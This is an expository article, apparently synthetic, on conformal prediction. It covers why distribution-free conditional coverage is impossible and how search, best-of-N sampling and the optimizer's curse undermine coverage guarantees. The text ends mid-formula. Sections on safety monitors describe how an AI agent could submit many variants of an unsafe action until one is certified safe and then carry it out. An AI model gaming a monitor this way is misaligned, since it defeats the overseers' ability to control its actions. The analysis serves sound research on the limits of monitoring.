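# Impossibility of distribution-free conditional guarantees against strong optimizers

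## Prediction sets and what their coverage averages over

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, is a statistical method that attaches a guarantee to the output of any predictive model. Instead of a single guess, it outputs a prediction set, a set of possible outcomes large enough to contain the true one with a probability the user picks, say 95%. That probability is an average over the inputs the model receives, which is reasonable when inputs simply arrive, as patients arrive at a clinic, but becomes a problem when something chooses them. For example, a program might search a million candidate molecules for the best predicted drug, or an AI agent might compare thousands of plans and carry out the one it predicts will work best. Such a process relies on the predictor only at the inputs it picks, and an average over all inputs does not show how often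 the sets fail there. The question is whether any guarantee of this kind can hold for the inputs a search selects, and under what assumptions.

### Split conformal prediction

Practitioners mostly use split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled data into two parts. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe it roughly as follows.

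1. Fit a model f to the first part of the data. Any model will do.
2. For each of the n examples in the second part, the calibration data, compute a score that measures how badly the model did. For a numerical outcome the usual score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the miscoverage level, the allowed probability that a set misses the truth, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.
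4. For a new input x, output every value y whose score is at most q. With absolute errors this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The split matters because a model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new cases, so a threshold computed from the training errors would be too low.

Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, in mmHg, and we calibrate with its errors on 19 held-out patients. Sorted, the errors are 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.1, 4.6, 5.0, 5.5, 6.1, 6.8, 7.4, 8.7 and 12.9. For α = 0.1 the rule uses the ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18th smallest, which is 8.7. A new patient with a predicted drop of 14 gets the interval [5.3, 22.7]. For α = 0.05 the rule uses the 19th smallest, which is the largest error, and the interval widens to [1.1, 26.9].

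### Why the sets cover the truth

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. Suppose the new patient's true error is known and added to the list of the other 19. If the new patient came from the same source as the others, their error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval at α = 0.1 contains the true outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error, which happens exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest of the 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

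In general the coverage is ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) prove this in a few lines in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The rule has a "+1" because the new case also takes up a rank. With 20 calibration errors and a 90% target, the rule takes the 19th smallest error, which covers with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. The 18th smallest, the obvious choice because 18 is 90% of 20, would cover with probability 18/21, about 86%.

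This argument holds for a model of any quality. A poor model makes large errors and so gets wide sets, but the coverage is the same. The score can also be something other than the absolute error. Dividing each error by an estimate of the noise at that input gives intervals whose width varies from patient to patient. For classification, one can use the estimated probability of each label and keep all labels above a cutoff. The choice of score strongly affects how useful the sets are and can make coverage more even across inputs, but the theorem guarantees the same average coverage for any score.

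The argument does require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable data can also be dependent in other ways. For example, suppose two binary variables equal (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. They tend to differ, but swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution. Exchangeability fails when the new case comes from a different process than the calibration cases, as it does when a search picks it.

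The argument uses nothing else about the data, so the guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds at a finite sample size for every distribution the data might come from. Unlike most of classical nonparametric statistics, conformal prediction doesn't even assume that the distribution is smooth in some sense, and its guarantee doesn't require the limit of infinite data, as many classical results do.

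It does require a minimum number of calibration examples. The list must have a ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th entry, so (1−α)(n+1) can be at most n. Rearranged, this says α(n+1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With fewer examples the threshold is infinite by convention, and the method outputs the trivial set, which contains every possible outcome. The 19 patients above are just enough for α = 0.05. With 18, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which doesn't exist. No other choice of threshold from the same list would help. When there are no ties, the new error is the largest of all n+1 with probability 1/(n+1), so if α is smaller than that, even the largest calibration error is too low a threshold. A miscoverage level of 1% takes 99 examples, and a level of one in a million takes 999,999. Guaranteeing that failures are very rare therefore requires many labelled examples, even before accounting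 for search.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

The property just proved is marginal coverage, which means that the prediction set contains the truth with probability at least 1−α on average over inputs. If X is the new input, Y its outcome and C(X) the prediction set, then P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires this probability at almost every individual input x, so that P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. Either property is a distribution-free guarantee when it holds for every distribution of the data.

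The blood-pressure setting comes from *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to show how much marginal and conditional coverage can differ. A doctor gives each patient a range for the expected drop in blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's statements are right for 95% of patients, averaged over everyone who might come in. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is high enough to compensate. If the under-25s are 4% of patients, the others need coverage of about 99%. Any group that makes up at most α of the population can go uncovered in this way. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2018) gives a milder example of a method with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups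 could object to the 5% figure.

Coverage can be this uneven under ordinary conditions. The interval in the worked example extends 8.7 mmHg on either side of the prediction for every patient. If the drug's effect varies a lot among young patients and little among old ones, the interval is too narrow for the young and wider than necessary for the old.

### Three averages in one probability

Marginal coverage is a probability over three sources of randomness: the calibration data, the next input, and the outcome given that input. These are easy to confuse, and a search can exploit only some of them.

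| Property | Calibration data | Test input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | averaged | averaged | averaged |
| Coverage of one particular calibration set | fixed | averaged | averaged |
| Conditional coverage | averaged | fixed | averaged |

The coverage guarantee averages over calibration sets, but a clinic calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. That threshold's coverage over all future patients may be above or below the target. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), provided (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number. Its mean is 1−α and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2). For the 19 patients and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, and about one calibration set in twelve leads to coverage below 80%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation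 falls below one point.

Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case that marginal coverage permits, in which a fraction α of possible data sets give 0% coverage on all future cases and the rest give 100%, so the average is still 1−α. They prove that full conformal prediction, which avoids splitting the data by refitting the model for every possible outcome, can come close to this worst case if the fitting algorithm is pathological enough. Split conformal prediction does not have this problem. Vovk proved that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, its miscoverage on future cases is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). This bound requires independent draws, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

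More data therefore reduces the error from an unlucky calibration sample, but the guarantee still averages over inputs. As n grows, the threshold settles at a fixed value and overall coverage settles near 1−α, while coverage for patients under 25 settles at whatever that threshold gives them. A clinic with ten million records could have almost exactly 95% coverage overall and still have prediction sets that miss the true outcome for every patient under 25.

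The average over outcomes is the least worrying of the three. Two patients with identical records may respond differently to the same drug, and even 95% conditional coverage allows up to 5% of the patients who share a record to have outcomes outside their interval. The amount of this randomness depends on the problem. If the input fully determines the outcome, as with a deterministic simulator, then for a given calibration set the coverage at each input is either 1 or 0, because the prediction set either contains the only possible outcome or misses it. 95% coverage then means that the sets are certain to miss on 5% of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur. If a search selects one of those inputs, its prediction set has no chance of containing the outcome.

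### When something else supplies the inputs

From here on, an optimizer is any process that chooses inputs or actions by searching for a high score. It need not have intelligence or intent. A chemist who ranks 10,000 molecules by predicted potency and synthesizes the top one is running an optimizer, and so is an AI agent that simulates many plans before acting on one.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. If the clinic opens a branch next to a university, it will see more young patients, but the drug will work on a 22-year-old just as it did before.

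The likelihood ratio measures the size of such a change at each input. It is the probability of an input or action under the new source, such as an optimizer, divided by its probability in the calibration data. If patients under 25 were 4% of the calibration data and are 40% of patients at the new branch, their likelihood ratio is 10, and the ratio for older patients is 60/96, or about 0.6. For continuous inputs, the ratio compares probability densities. Where the new source produces inputs that the calibration source never produces, the ratio is infinite, and the calibration data give no information about coverage there without an assumption that links those inputs to the others.

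In the clinic example, the shift alone would cut coverage from 95% to about 59%, with the same drug, model and threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues measured the effect of a milder shift on 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times, each time fitting a linear regression to a quarter of the records, calibrating at a 90% target on another quarter and testing on the remaining half. Coverage averaged 90.2%. They then resampled the test records to shift the typical values of two of the five input variables, frequency and a measure of air-flow thickness, without changing any record's outcome. Average coverage fell to 82.2%, so misses became nearly twice as common. The resampling followed a formula fixed in advance and did not search for inputs where the intervals fail. Coverage may fall much further under an optimizer that favors high predicted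 scores, because a high predicted score is sometimes a sign of prediction error.

An optimizer also tends to use what the model learned from earlier data. In ordinary covariate shift, the new input distribution is fixed beforehand. If it depends on the data already collected, the shift is called feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) treats this as a separate setting.

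Angelopoulos and colleagues note that conditional coverage implies coverage under every covariate shift. If the sets cover 95% of the time at each input, no reweighting of the inputs can bring the average below 95%. But conditional coverage still averages over calibration sets. Suppose each calibration set leaves a different 5% or so of inputs uncovered, so that any given input is missed by only one calibration set in twenty. Conditional coverage then holds at every input, but a search whose choices depend on the calibration data could in principle find a missed input every time. Conditional coverage is therefore too weak against such a search, and for continuously varying inputs no distribution-free method can provide even that unless its sets are about as uninformative as the trivial one.

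## Why coverage at every input is impossible without assumptions

The best evidence about coverage at a particular input would be many outcomes observed at that input, but when inputs vary continuously, the calibration data contain none. Two patients may have the same age and weight when rounded to whole numbers, but with enough decimal places every record is unique. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of information in the data about how widely outcomes vary at the new input. A method can use outcomes from similar patients if it assumes that they respond similarly, but a distribution-free guarantee must also hold when they don't.

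### The theorem

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk, in a paper first published the same year, proved a theorem about this difficulty. Barber and colleagues restate it roughly as follows. If a method uses n labelled examples and has conditional coverage of at least 1−α under every possible distribution of the data, then for any actual distribution P, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero.

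An input has probability zero when it is a single point on a continuous scale. A patient's weight may well lie between 70 and 71 kg, but the probability that it equals any exact number is zero. An infinite expected length means that the sets are infinitely long on average over the labelled examples the method might receive.

The theorem applies for every n to any rule that turns n labelled examples and a new input into a set, whether or not the rule uses conformal prediction. Its conclusion holds under every P, including very simple ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a method therefore cannot output narrow intervals when the data follow a smooth curve and very wide ones only when the data are erratic. A finite sample from a smooth distribution looks just like a sample from a distribution with a sharp spike somewhere between the observed points, so a method that must cover the spike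 has to output wide sets in both cases.

The idea is older than conformal prediction. In 1956, R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage showed that no finite sample gives a useful confidence interval for the mean of an unrestricted distribution, because an enormous value with a tiny probability can shift the mean but almost never appear in the sample.

### The proof

The argument below is close to Vovk's proof for finitely many labels. Let P be the actual distribution, and suppose for now that each individual input has probability zero. Let y be any outcome, however absurd, such as a drop in blood pressure of 500 mmHg.

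1. Choose a region A of inputs with a small probability ε. Because no single input has positive probability, ε can be as small as desired.
2. Define a second distribution Q. Inputs are exactly as common under Q as under P, and outside A the outcomes behave the same way too. Inside A, the outcome under Q is always y.
3. Compare samples of n examples from P and Q. The probability that any of the n inputs falls in A is at most nε, and samples with no input in A are equally likely under both distributions. The probability of any event that depends only on the sample therefore differs between P and Q by at most nε.
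4. The method has conditional coverage under every distribution, including Q. Under Q the outcome in A is certain to be y, so covering the outcome there means including y. At almost every x in A, the set C(x) must then contain y with probability at least 1−α when the sample comes from Q.
5. By step 3, C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1−α−nε when the sample comes from P.
6. Divide all inputs into regions of probability at most ε and repeat the argument for each region. The bound in step 5 then holds at almost every input. The method doesn't depend on ε, so ε can shrink to zero, which leaves a probability of at least 1−α.

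Suppose a clinic has 10,000 labelled records and A is a narrow combination of age, weight and test results that one patient in a million has. At least 99% of samples of this size contain no such patient. A method with 95% conditional coverage must therefore include a 500 mmHg drop in blood pressure in its prediction set for such patients with probability at least 94%, even if no real patient could have that response. If only one patient in a billion has the combination, the probability is at least 94.999%.

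The same 95% bound holds for every other outcome. The expected length of C(x) is the integral over all y of the probability that C(x) contains y. On average, C(x) must therefore contain at least 950 mmHg of the range from 0 to 1,000 mmHg. Over all real numbers, its expected length is infinite.

Blood pressure has limits, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves a corresponding result for bounded outcomes, that the expected length of the prediction set is at least 1−α times the length of the range. If the drop must lie between −50 and 100 mmHg and α = 0.05, the expected length is at least 142.5 mmHg out of a possible 150.

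The same paper explains the result in terms of statistical tests. Leaving y out of the set at x amounts to rejecting the hypothesis that y is the outcome there. Under conditional coverage, the probability of a wrong rejection is at most α. But the calibration data look the same whether or not y is the outcome at x, so the method rejects y equally often in both cases, and the probability of a correct rejection is also at most α.

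Vovk's version of the theorem says that at almost every input of probability zero, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α. This rules out an infinite average that comes only from rare samples with enormous sets, while most samples give short ones. Duchi states the theorem in this form too, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*. To prove it, Vovk changes step 2 so that outcomes in A are spread evenly over a very wide range. A set of length 100 covers at most 1% of a range of length 10,000. If the method output sets of limited length with probability noticeably above α, it would miss too often under such a distribution.

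The probability 1−α in these results cannot be any higher, because a useless method attains it. This method ignores the data. It outputs the set of all possible outcomes with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise, so its coverage is exactly 1−α at every input. The theorem implies that no method with distribution-free conditional coverage improves on this one in expected size.

Lei and Wasserman reach the stronger conclusion that, with probability 1, the sets have unbounded lengths near any such input. Their proof requires coverage for each calibration set separately, as would protection against a search that uses the calibration data. This requirement rules out even an occasional empty set.

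The theorem doesn't apply when assumptions rule out Q. In the textbook model of linear regression, the average outcome is a linear function of the inputs, and the errors are normally distributed with the same variance everywhere. Tibshirani and colleagues show that under this model, the standard prediction interval has finite length and covers with probability exactly 1−α at every input. A sudden jump to 500 mmHg in a small region would contradict the linear model, so the interval's guarantee doesn't apply there.

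### Safe or unsafe: the version for finitely many labels

The proof also works when outcomes are labels instead of numbers. If there are K possible labels, the prediction set must contain each one with probability at least 1−α at almost every input that has probability zero. The expected number of labels in the set is the sum of these K probabilities, so it is at least (1−α)K. An image classifier with 100 classes and α = 0.05 would have to list at least 95 of them on average.

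Suppose a monitor examines each action an AI agent proposes and outputs a set containing "safe", "unsafe" or both. It certifies an action when the set contains only "safe". If the monitor has distribution-free conditional coverage with α = 0.05, its set must include "unsafe" with probability at least 95% for almost every action that never repeats exactly. It can therefore certify such an action with probability at most 5%. The same limit applies to sets that contain only "unsafe", so the monitor outputs both labels for such an action with probability at least 90%.

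This limit holds even if every action is safe, and more calibration data do not relax it. Raising α doesn't help much either. With α = 0.3, the monitor could certify 30% of actions, but it would also be allowed to certify an unsafe action 30% of the time. Whatever α is, the monitor can certify safe actions no more often than it is allowed to certify unsafe ones, so a certificate need not be evidence of safety.

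The monitor could instead report an estimated probability that the action is unsafe, with a confidence interval around it, but a similar limit applies. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) cites a 2020 proof by Rina Foygel Barber for the case of two labels and inputs that never repeat. She proved that the expected length of any distribution-free confidence interval for a label's probability at a given input does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

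### Inputs that occur more than once

The theorem does not apply to inputs with positive probability. For such an input x, a method can discard every calibration example with a different input and apply the usual conformal rule to the rest. Vovk notes that this gives conditional coverage at x, and narrow sets if x occurs often enough. Step 1 of the proof fails here because any region containing x is at least as probable as x itself.

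When there are only finitely many possible inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a separate threshold for each one. This achieves conditional coverage at every input, but an input that is absent from the calibration data gets an infinite threshold and hence the trivial set. With α = 0.05, so does any input that appears fewer than 19 times. Collecting 19 examples of an input with a probability of one in a million would take about 19 million labelled examples on average.

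Text might seem to benefit from the exemption. There are only finitely many strings up to a given length, so each one can have positive probability, and numbers stored on a computer are discrete in the same way. But the proof still gives nearly the same result for rare inputs. Take A to be a single input with probability p. The probability that it is absent from n examples is (1−p)ⁿ, so the set at that input must contain any given outcome with probability at least

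(1−p)ⁿ − α.

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 94% when p is one in a million, the same as in the continuous example. It falls to about 32% when p is one in 10,000, and it no longer imposes any constraint when p is one in 1,000.

The exemption therefore helps with inputs that the calibration data are likely to contain, such as common greetings sent to a chatbot. Most long prompts, programs and agent plans occur at most once. There are 10²⁰⁰ sequences of 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a calibration set can include almost none of even the tiny fraction that make sense. A robot's sensor readings also rarely repeat exactly.

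Rounding can make inputs repeat, for instance by recording only each patient's sex and age to the nearest decade. But the guarantee then holds on average over patients with the same rounded record, and coverage can still be poor for some of them.

### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

The theorem relies on regions of vanishing probability, so a natural response is to ignore very small regions. Barber and colleagues study a weaker requirement, that the sets cover with average probability at least 1−α within every group of inputs that has probability at least δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the doctor's intervals must be right for at least 95% of patients in any group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the property for every δ above zero gives conditional coverage.

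Lemma 1 of their paper gives an easy way to meet this requirement, which is to run any method with marginal coverage at miscoverage level αδ instead of α. The sets then miss with overall probability at most αδ. Even if all the misses fall within one group of probability δ, the miss rate in that group is at most αδ/δ = α. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means using 99.5% intervals for everyone to ensure 95% coverage in each such group.

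Lemma 2 generalizes this by sometimes outputting an empty set. Choose a number c between 0 and 1, and build sets with marginal miscoverage cαδ. By Lemma 1, these sets cover with probability at least 1−cα in every group of probability δ. Then output each set with probability (1−α)/(1−cα), and the empty set otherwise. Coverage in each group is at least

(1−α)/(1−cα) × (1−cα) = 1−α.

Setting c = 1 gives Lemma 1. When c = 0, the initial sets must never miss, which leaves the useless method that outputs everything or nothing.

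Neither lemma uses any information about which groups are hard to predict, so a cleverer method might be expected to do better. Theorem 2 shows that essentially none can. Let L(1−a) be the shortest expected length that sets with marginal coverage 1−a can have under P, even if their designer knows P exactly. If P has no repeating inputs, any method that meets the requirement for every distribution has an expected length of at least

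the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ).

This is the length that Lemma 2 would give with the best c and marginal method. Barber and colleagues point to earlier work showing that split conformal prediction comes close to L when the fitted model is accurate and the errors are well behaved, so the bound is nearly attainable. As *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) summarizes the result, non-trivial sets become possible for groups of probability at least δ, but unconditional methods always yield them as a trivial corollary.

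The theorem holds because "every group" includes groups that nobody could identify in advance. One such group is the 10% of patients whose responses turn out to be the most extreme for people with their records. The key lemma in the proof shows that the sets must cover at least 95% of these patients too, even though the requirement seems to apply only to groups defined by inputs and this group also depends on outcomes.

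To prove it, Barber and colleagues draw a list of M ordinary cases and M extreme ones, where M is very large. They then define a new distribution that picks cases from this list, choosing an extreme one 10% of the time. A sample from this distribution is almost impossible to tell apart from a sample from P, because the only difference is the small chance, at most about n²/M, of picking the same entry on the list twice. Under the new distribution, the inputs alone identify the extreme cases, because every record on the list is unique. These inputs have a total probability of 10%, so the requirement applies to them. As M grows, the difference from P disappears, so the conclusion also holds for P.

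If the sets are intervals around the typical response, all their misses are among the most extreme outcomes. If they cover 95% of the most extreme tenth, they therefore miss at most 0.5% of all outcomes, which is the level Lemma 1 uses.

### The cost when errors are normal

Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every patient, and that the average response to the drug is known for each record. The shortest sets are then intervals centred on the average, and their half-width comes from the normal distribution. The minimum number of calibration examples is 1/(αδ) − 1, by the same rule as for ordinary split conformal prediction. For α = 0.05:

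| Smallest protected group (δ) | Overall miscoverage (αδ) | Half-width of interval | Minimum calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (marginal coverage) | 0.05 | 1.96σ | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2.81σ | 199 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 4.06σ | 19,999 |

With σ = 5 mmHg, the half-widths are 9.8, 14.0 and 20.3 mmHg.

These half-widths use c = 1, so they are lower bounds only if no smaller c gives a shorter expected length. No smaller c does in any of the three rows, because the expected length decreases as c rises to 1. The difference is small for δ = 0.001, where c = 0.9 would give an average half-width of 4.059σ instead of 4.056σ. For δ = 0.0001, the best c is about 0.87, but using it shortens the sets by less than 0.1%.

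For normal errors, protecting every group of one in a thousand roughly doubles the width of the intervals and multiplies the minimum calibration data by about a thousand. The intervals widen so little because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Under a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which very large errors are much more common, the three half-widths would be about 12.7, 127 and 12,700 times the distribution's scale.

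The amount of calibration data needed does not depend on the shape of the errors, and it may be the greater obstacle when a search picks the inputs. Suppose a program considers only inputs whose predicted scores are in the top millionth. Guaranteeing coverage for that group through Lemma 1 requires a δ of one in a million, which takes 19,999,999 labelled examples at α = 0.05. Requiring coverage only for groups from a limited class can reduce this number, because the method no longer has to cover groups such as "patients with extreme outcomes".

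### What a particular predictor can still do

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, and it does not imply that any particular predictor covers badly in practice. If a drug's effect varies smoothly with age and weight, with equal noise for everyone, then an accurate model with a 95% split conformal interval will cover about 95% of the time for every patient. Because its intervals are short, the theorem implies that its coverage fails at some inputs under other distributions, but the clinic's patients need not follow any of those. The clinic cannot rule them out from its data alone, because the same data could have come from a distribution with an unusual response in some region it never sampled.

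The result applies at each finite sample size, but Vovk notes that methods can still approach conditional coverage as the data grow. Lei and Wasserman construct one that does so when the distribution is sufficiently smooth.

The theorem also doesn't imply that failures are easy to find. The region A in the proof can be anywhere and arbitrarily small. If it has a probability of one in a million, random testing takes about a million tries on average to hit it. A search finds such a region faster only if something guides it there, such as a predictor that gives high scores to the inputs where it is most wrong.

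Marginal coverage limits how common inputs with high miss rates can be. If the overall miss rate is at most 5%, then by Markov's inequality, inputs with a miss rate of 50% or more can make up at most 10% of the population, since otherwise they alone would push the average above 5%. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses the inequality to derive lower bounds on coverage that hold for most inputs without any assumptions about the distribution.

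Colombo also gives a tighter bound based on how much coverage varies between inputs, which one can estimate from data. For example, if the miss rate averages 5% and has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across inputs, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most about 1.2% of inputs have a miss rate of 50% or more. These percentages weight inputs by how often they occur in the original population, so they don't limit how often a search selects inputs with high miss rates.

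## How search turns rare misses into likely ones

Marginal coverage weights each input by how often it occurs, and an optimizer replaces those weights with its own. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on which weights the optimizer can produce. If it can produce every possible weighting, only coverage conditional on each input is adequate, and the theorem rules out a distribution-free guarantee of that kind.

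### Coverage under every covariate shift

Conditional coverage implies coverage under every covariate shift, and the converse is also true. Suppose coverage is below 95% at every input in some group with positive probability. A covariate shift could make all new inputs come from this group. Coverage under that shift is an average over the group alone, so it is also below 95%. A method with 95% coverage under every shift therefore has no such group, which means it has conditional coverage.

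Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, express this equivalence in a formula for coverage of exactly 1−α. For coverage of at least 1−α it becomes

E[ f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α)) ] ≥ 0 for every non-negative function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Up to a constant factor, f is the likelihood ratio of a shift. A constant f gives marginal coverage. An f that equals 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for everyone else gives coverage for the under-25s, and allowing every f gives conditional coverage.

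An unrestricted optimizer might concentrate on any group of inputs, however small. A guarantee against it must hold for every f, so the theorem applies. A useful guarantee must therefore restrict the optimizer or assume something about the distribution.

### The best of N draws

One simple way to restrict an optimizer is to limit the number of candidates it considers. Suppose it draws N inputs from the same source as the calibration data, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. A chemist who ranks a random sample of molecules does this. Language model developers call the procedure best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n responses to a prompt and a scoring function picks one.

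Suppose the prediction sets always miss on 1% of inputs and always cover on the rest, and that the inputs in the 1% always score highest. The highest-scoring of N draws then comes from the 1% whenever any draw does, so its set misses with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This is 9.6% for 10 draws, 63.4% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000.

No score can do much worse than this. The winner is one of the N draws, so its set can miss only if at least one of the N sets misses. Each set misses with probability at most α, so the probability of at least one miss is at most Nα. This bound holds however the optimizer chooses the winner, even if the choice depends on the prediction sets or the true outcomes.

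The likelihood ratio leads to the same factor. Let F be the fraction of the source's inputs that score below x. For x to win, it must be one of the N draws and the other N−1 must all score lower, so when scores never tie the likelihood ratio at x is

N × F^(N−1).

With 10 draws, the ratio is about 0.02 for an input with the median score and approaches 10 for the highest-scoring inputs. It never exceeds N, the number of draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact distribution for a finite set of possible responses in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and the ratio is again at most N. The ratio can be much lower than N if some responses are common. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely responses, so best-of-N sampling can at most double the probability of the better one, however large N is.

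Running the conformal method at a miscoverage level of 0.05/N keeps the winner's miss probability at 5%, but the minimum number of calibration examples then grows in proportion to N.

| Draws (N) | Worst-case miss probability for the winner at α = 0.01 | Miscoverage level for at most 5% error | Minimum calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.005 | 199 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.0005 | 1,999 |
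| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.00005 | 19,999 |

These are the same numbers as for coverage in every group of probability at least δ = 1/N. Among all optimizers whose likelihood ratio is at most N, the most harmful one picks only from the 1/N of inputs with the highest miss rates. When inputs never repeat, coverage against all of these optimizers is therefore equivalent to coverage in every group of probability at least 1/N. The hardness result of Barber and colleagues then applies, so no distribution-free method does essentially better than dividing α by N.

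Best-of-N is slightly weaker than the most harmful optimizer because its likelihood ratio approaches N only for the highest scores. With 1,000 draws, a miscoverage level of 0.0000513 is enough to keep the winner's miss probability at 5%, which requires about 19,500 calibration examples, compared with 19,999 for the most harmful optimizer.

Training a model can have the same effect as searching with a much larger N. Developers often use reinforcement learning to raise a language model's scores while limiting its KL divergence from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the new model's outputs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) compares the resulting model with best-of-n sampling, assuming that each word depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text and that the score is a sum of local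 scores. As outputs get longer, the divergence per word between the two methods' outputs shrinks to zero, provided n grows exponentially with length. If training allows a divergence of 0.01 per word, the total over 1,000 words is 10, and the matching n is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With N that large, Nα exceeds 1 even when α is one in 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. The comparison is only a rough guide to miss probabilities, because a small difference per word can add up over a long output.

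### An optimizer that sees the prediction sets

Conditional coverage would not be enough against an optimizer that sees the prediction sets before it chooses an input. A useless method that outputs the empty set with probability α, and the set of every possible outcome otherwise, has conditional coverage. But the optimizer can pick an input whose set is empty, which is certain to miss. If α = 0.05 and the method randomizes independently at each input, the probability that at least one of 100 inputs has an empty set is 99.4%.

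A user might notice an empty set and reject it, but the same problem arises with sets that look informative. Suppose a monitor ignores the action an AI agent proposes and outputs {safe} with probability 5% and {safe, unsafe} otherwise. Its set omits the true label 5% of the time if the action is unsafe and never if the action is safe, so the monitor has 95% conditional coverage. An agent that submits 100 variants of an unsafe action has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one certified as safe. If it then carries out a certified variant, the prediction set for that action is certain to be wrong.

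*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives conditions under which conditional coverage protects the selected case. The data must be independent, and the selection may depend only on the inputs of the new cases. Ranking molecules with a model fitted to separate data meets the second condition. Using the prediction sets to select molecules violates it, because the sets also depend on the calibration data and on any random choices the method makes.

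The Nα bound still holds in both examples. If the agent submits only two variants, the probability that the monitor certifies at least one is at most 10%. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore give protection that conditional coverage does not.

### Selecting on predicted value

The calculation for the best of N assumed that the inputs where the sets miss score highest. An optimizer that doesn't know where the predictor is wrong can still find such inputs by selecting on the predicted value alone, because a high prediction is often partly a result of error. Gibbs and colleagues point out that a method for predicting how strongly drug candidates bind can have valid marginal coverage and still understate the uncertainty for the most promising candidates.

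In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen alternative is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased (correct on average for that alternative).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased and we choose the alternative with the highest one, its estimate is on average no lower than its true value. The chosen alternative has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best alternative, and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best alternative. That difference averages zero for the truly best alternative because the estimates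 are unbiased, so it averages at least zero for the chosen one.

If the alternatives are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three alternatives and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller when the true values differ, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best alternative. For three alternatives whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) give this last figure in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, replacing the original paper's 0.22 after finding an error in their simulation.

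Errors that the alternatives share do less harm than independent ones. Suppose two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err in the same direction, they are equal and too high 50% of the time, so selection adds no bias.

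*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that propose changes to themselves, test them and keep the best. For K candidates tested on fresh data, the measured gain of the best one overstates its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

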